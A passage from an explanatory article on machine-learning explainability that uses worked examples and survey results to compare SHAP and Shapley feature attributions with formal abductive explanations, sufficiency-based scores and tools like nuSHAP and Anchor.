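To compute the score of x4, we need the classifier's average output before and after fixing x4 at 1. By symmetry, this depends only on how many of the other features are already fixed:

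| Other features fixed at 1 | Average with x4 free | Average with x4 fixed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 6/16 | 3/16 |
| one | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| two | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x4 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its score is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four scores must add up to −3/16, which is the output, 0, minus the average output, 3/16. That leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each of the other three features, so x4, the irrelevant feature, has the largest score in absolute value.

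To find out how common such cases are, researchers checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables on all 16 inputs. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, reports the share of functions with at least one problematic instance:

| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
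| a relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% |
| an irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.90% |

These percentages are higher than the rate for single decisions, because a function is counted if just one of its 16 instances is bad. An irrelevant feature has the highest score in 1,664 of the 1,048,576 instances, or 0.16%, and an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10% of instances. Most trained functions are also far from random truth tables, but the check does show that the example above is not an isolated case.

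The SHAP tool introduces sampling error on top of any problems with the exact Shapley values. Marques-Silva cites experiments that found little or no correlation between the tool's scores and the exact values. The exact values can be computed for some models, and this takes polynomial time for models compiled into a d-DNNF.

### Two different questions

One defense of attribution is that it measures something different. An abductive explanation identifies features that are enough to guarantee the predicted class, whereas a Shapley score measures how much fixing a feature changes the average output. Even an irrelevant feature can easily change that average.

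The toy applicant (1,0,0) has collateral but neither a steady income nor a clean record. The only explanation of the approval is {x1}. The Shapley scores are 11/24 for x1 and −1/24 for each of the others. The negative scores are informative, although they would count as a problem in the first row of the table above. Without a steady income, the average approval rate falls from 5/8 to 1/2, so the missing income counts against this applicant until we take into account the collateral, which guarantees approval.

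For (1,1,1), the scores are 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24, so collateral raises the average approval rate more than twice as much as either of the other features. The explanations {x1} and {x2, x3} do not rank the features. The scores also depend on the bank's decisions about quite different applicants. If the bank started to approve people with none of the three attributes, the explanations for (1,1,1) would stay the same, but the scores would fall to 4/24, 1/24 and 1/24.

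Conversely, the scores don't show that collateral is enough by itself, or that income helps only together with a clean record. They can also be the same for two loan classifiers with different rules. Suppose one approves applicants with at least two of the three attributes, and the other approves those with an odd number of them. For (1,1,1), every feature scores 1/6 under both, even though any two attributes guarantee approval under the first, while an applicant who loses any one of the three is refused under the second.

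The dispute is partly about what "influence" means. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to classifiers in 2010, wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is true of a feature that doesn't affect the model's output on any input. In the four-feature example, x4 affects the output on other inputs, because class 1 is impossible when x4 is 0. Its positive score correctly shows that x4 = 1 moves the average towards class 1, away from the actual prediction. It is a mistake to ignore the sign and read the largest number as the main reason for class 0. Marques-Silva's warning is justified because people commonly present SHAP scores as a ranking of importance, but the scores can still be useful as a summary of averages.

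Another of his examples, which Olivier Létoffé devised in 2024, is harder to defend in this way. A model with two yes-or-no features outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs −2 if x2 is 0 and 2 if x2 is 1. For the instance (1,1), x1 alone determines the output, and x2 is irrelevant. If x1 comes first in the order, fixing it raises the average output from 0.5 to 1. If it comes second, fixing it lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 gets a score of 0, while x2 gets 0.5. Replacing −2 and 2 with other numbers can give x2 any score.

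### A different game

Marques-Silva attributes these results to the game used in SHAP, where the value of a set of features is the model's average output, rather than to Shapley's formula. The formula divides the winnings of any game, so researchers can keep it and define the value of a set of features differently.

A small change is to replace the classifier's output with 1 if it equals the output for the instance being explained, and with 0 otherwise. In Létoffé's example, x1 then scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0, as they should. If the only classes are 0 and 1, however, this changes at most the signs of the scores, so the four-feature counterexample still holds.

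Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva therefore proposed a game in which a set of features is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature's score is the share of orderings of the features in which adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure a committee member's voting power, with winning coalitions in place of sufficient sets.

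With this game, a feature has a positive score exactly when it is relevant. If adding feature i makes an insufficient set sufficient, the enlarged set contains an abductive explanation, which must include i because the set was insufficient without it. Conversely, if an abductive explanation includes i, its other features are insufficient on their own and become sufficient when i is added. In the four-feature example, x1, x2 and x3 each get 1/3 and x4 gets 0.

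Other researchers compute scores directly from the list of abductive explanations. Jinqiang Yu and colleagues use the share of explanations that contain the feature. Gagan Biradar and colleagues studied several voting indices, one of which gives each explanation an equal weight and divides it equally among its features. For the toy applicant (1,1,1), the results are:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
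| SHAP's game, uniform inputs | 5/24 | 2/24 | 2/24 |
| share of explanations containing the feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| each explanation's weight divided among its features | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley's formula with the sufficiency game | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The formal scores disagree with each other, so deriving a score from logic does not settle how important a feature is. The sufficiency game also gives every insufficient set a value of 0, so a set of features that guarantees the class on all but one of a million inputs scores the same as the empty set. And the scores have no sign, so they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction.

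Computing these scores exactly may require a sufficiency test for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features. The program nuSHAP instead estimates them from random orders of the features, using enough orders to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of the true value with probability at least 98.5%. It also tests sufficiency only on a sample, such as the training data, because solver calls on a complex model would take too long. The statistical guarantee therefore covers only the scores for that sample.

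Marques-Silva compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure that is 1 if the top five features match in order and 0 if none of them match. With SHAP's scores ranked by absolute size, the average was 0.84 on the iris data, 0.42 on spambase, 0.31 on adult, 0.08 on coil2000 and 0.00 on handwritten digits. He concludes that SHAP's results are of very poor quality. The figures alone don't establish that, because the two programs estimate different quantities, so even a perfect version of SHAP could rank the features differently from nuSHAP. They show that the choice of game greatly affects the rankings on larger problems.

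nuSHAP was faster on six of the datasets and slower on five, most of them small. On the digits, SHAP took almost six times as long. Marques-Silva describes nuSHAP as still a prototype.

### What the proof costs

For tree ensembles, running time is no longer a good reason to prefer a heuristic method. On the majority-vote forests of Izza and Marques-Silva, Anchor took about 14 times as long as the solver on average. Heuristic methods do have an advantage on neural networks, because LIME, Anchor and SHAP can run on a network of any size, while proofs for all but small networks cover only inputs near the instance.

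A solver needs the model's complete structure and weights, which a company may refuse to share with an outside auditor. The heuristic methods only have to run the model, but they need data to estimate which inputs are realistic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that a deployed model's training data may be unavailable, or may no longer resemble the inputs the model receives. An abductive explanation requires no data because it makes no assumption about which inputs are likely.

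This independence from data makes explanations longer, sometimes too long to use, as with the 36 readings for the sonar data. A user can set a heuristic tool to show only the top five features, but it then leaves out some that the prediction depends on.

A decision can also have many equally valid formal explanations, so a bank could choose one that omits an embarrassing feature and still truthfully report a sufficient reason. Exact Shapley scores avoid this choice because each feature has only one score for a given distribution. But the bank can influence the scores by assuming a different distribution, and sampling can make a heuristic tool give different answers for the same instance. For a contested decision, a better safeguard is to ask whether the feature is necessary or relevant, because the answer doesn't depend on which explanation the bank chooses.

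Proving an explanation correct also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. In their experiments, Ignatiev, Izza, Hu and their colleagues measured running time, explanation length and correctness, but did not test whether people make better decisions with formal explanations. This weakness is common in explainability research. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to measure how faithful the explanations were to the model.

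In a survey of practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share had trouble explaining the results to end users. Formal methods largely solve the first problem. They may well make the second worse, since a user has to understand that "sufficient" means the listed feature values guarantee the prediction for every input that has them, and that a feature missing from one explanation may appear in another.

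### Which method to use

A formal explanation makes sense when a false rule could do serious harm or someone may challenge the decision, provided that a solver can handle the model. Solvers can handle most credit-scoring models built from trees. For a refused applicant, a contrastive explanation with value ranges is usually more useful than any list of scores. Questions about protected attributes also require a solver, because a low SHAP score for age doesn't prove that age could not have changed the decision.

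SHAP is more useful to a developer who wants to know why a model's output is unusually high or low compared with its average. If a patient's identification number gets a large score in a medical model, that is worth investigating, whether or not the number appears in an abductive explanation. The signs of the scores also matter, and a score near zero is not evidence that a feature is harmless.

LIME can give a quick impression of how a large model behaves near one input when the model can only be queried. Anchor suits users who want a rule and can accept exceptions. They should report the rule's precision with the input distribution used to estimate it, since the same rule can have a precision of 0.99 on one distribution and 0.67 on another.

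Where both kinds of method can run, combining them takes little computation. One solver call checks whether an anchor is sufficient. If it isn't, the deletion loop can repair it by starting from all the features and trying to drop the anchor's features last. For the virginica flower with petal length 5.5 and petal width 2.0, the anchor "petal width" is not sufficient. The loop drops both sepal measurements but has to keep petal length, so it returns petal length and petal width.
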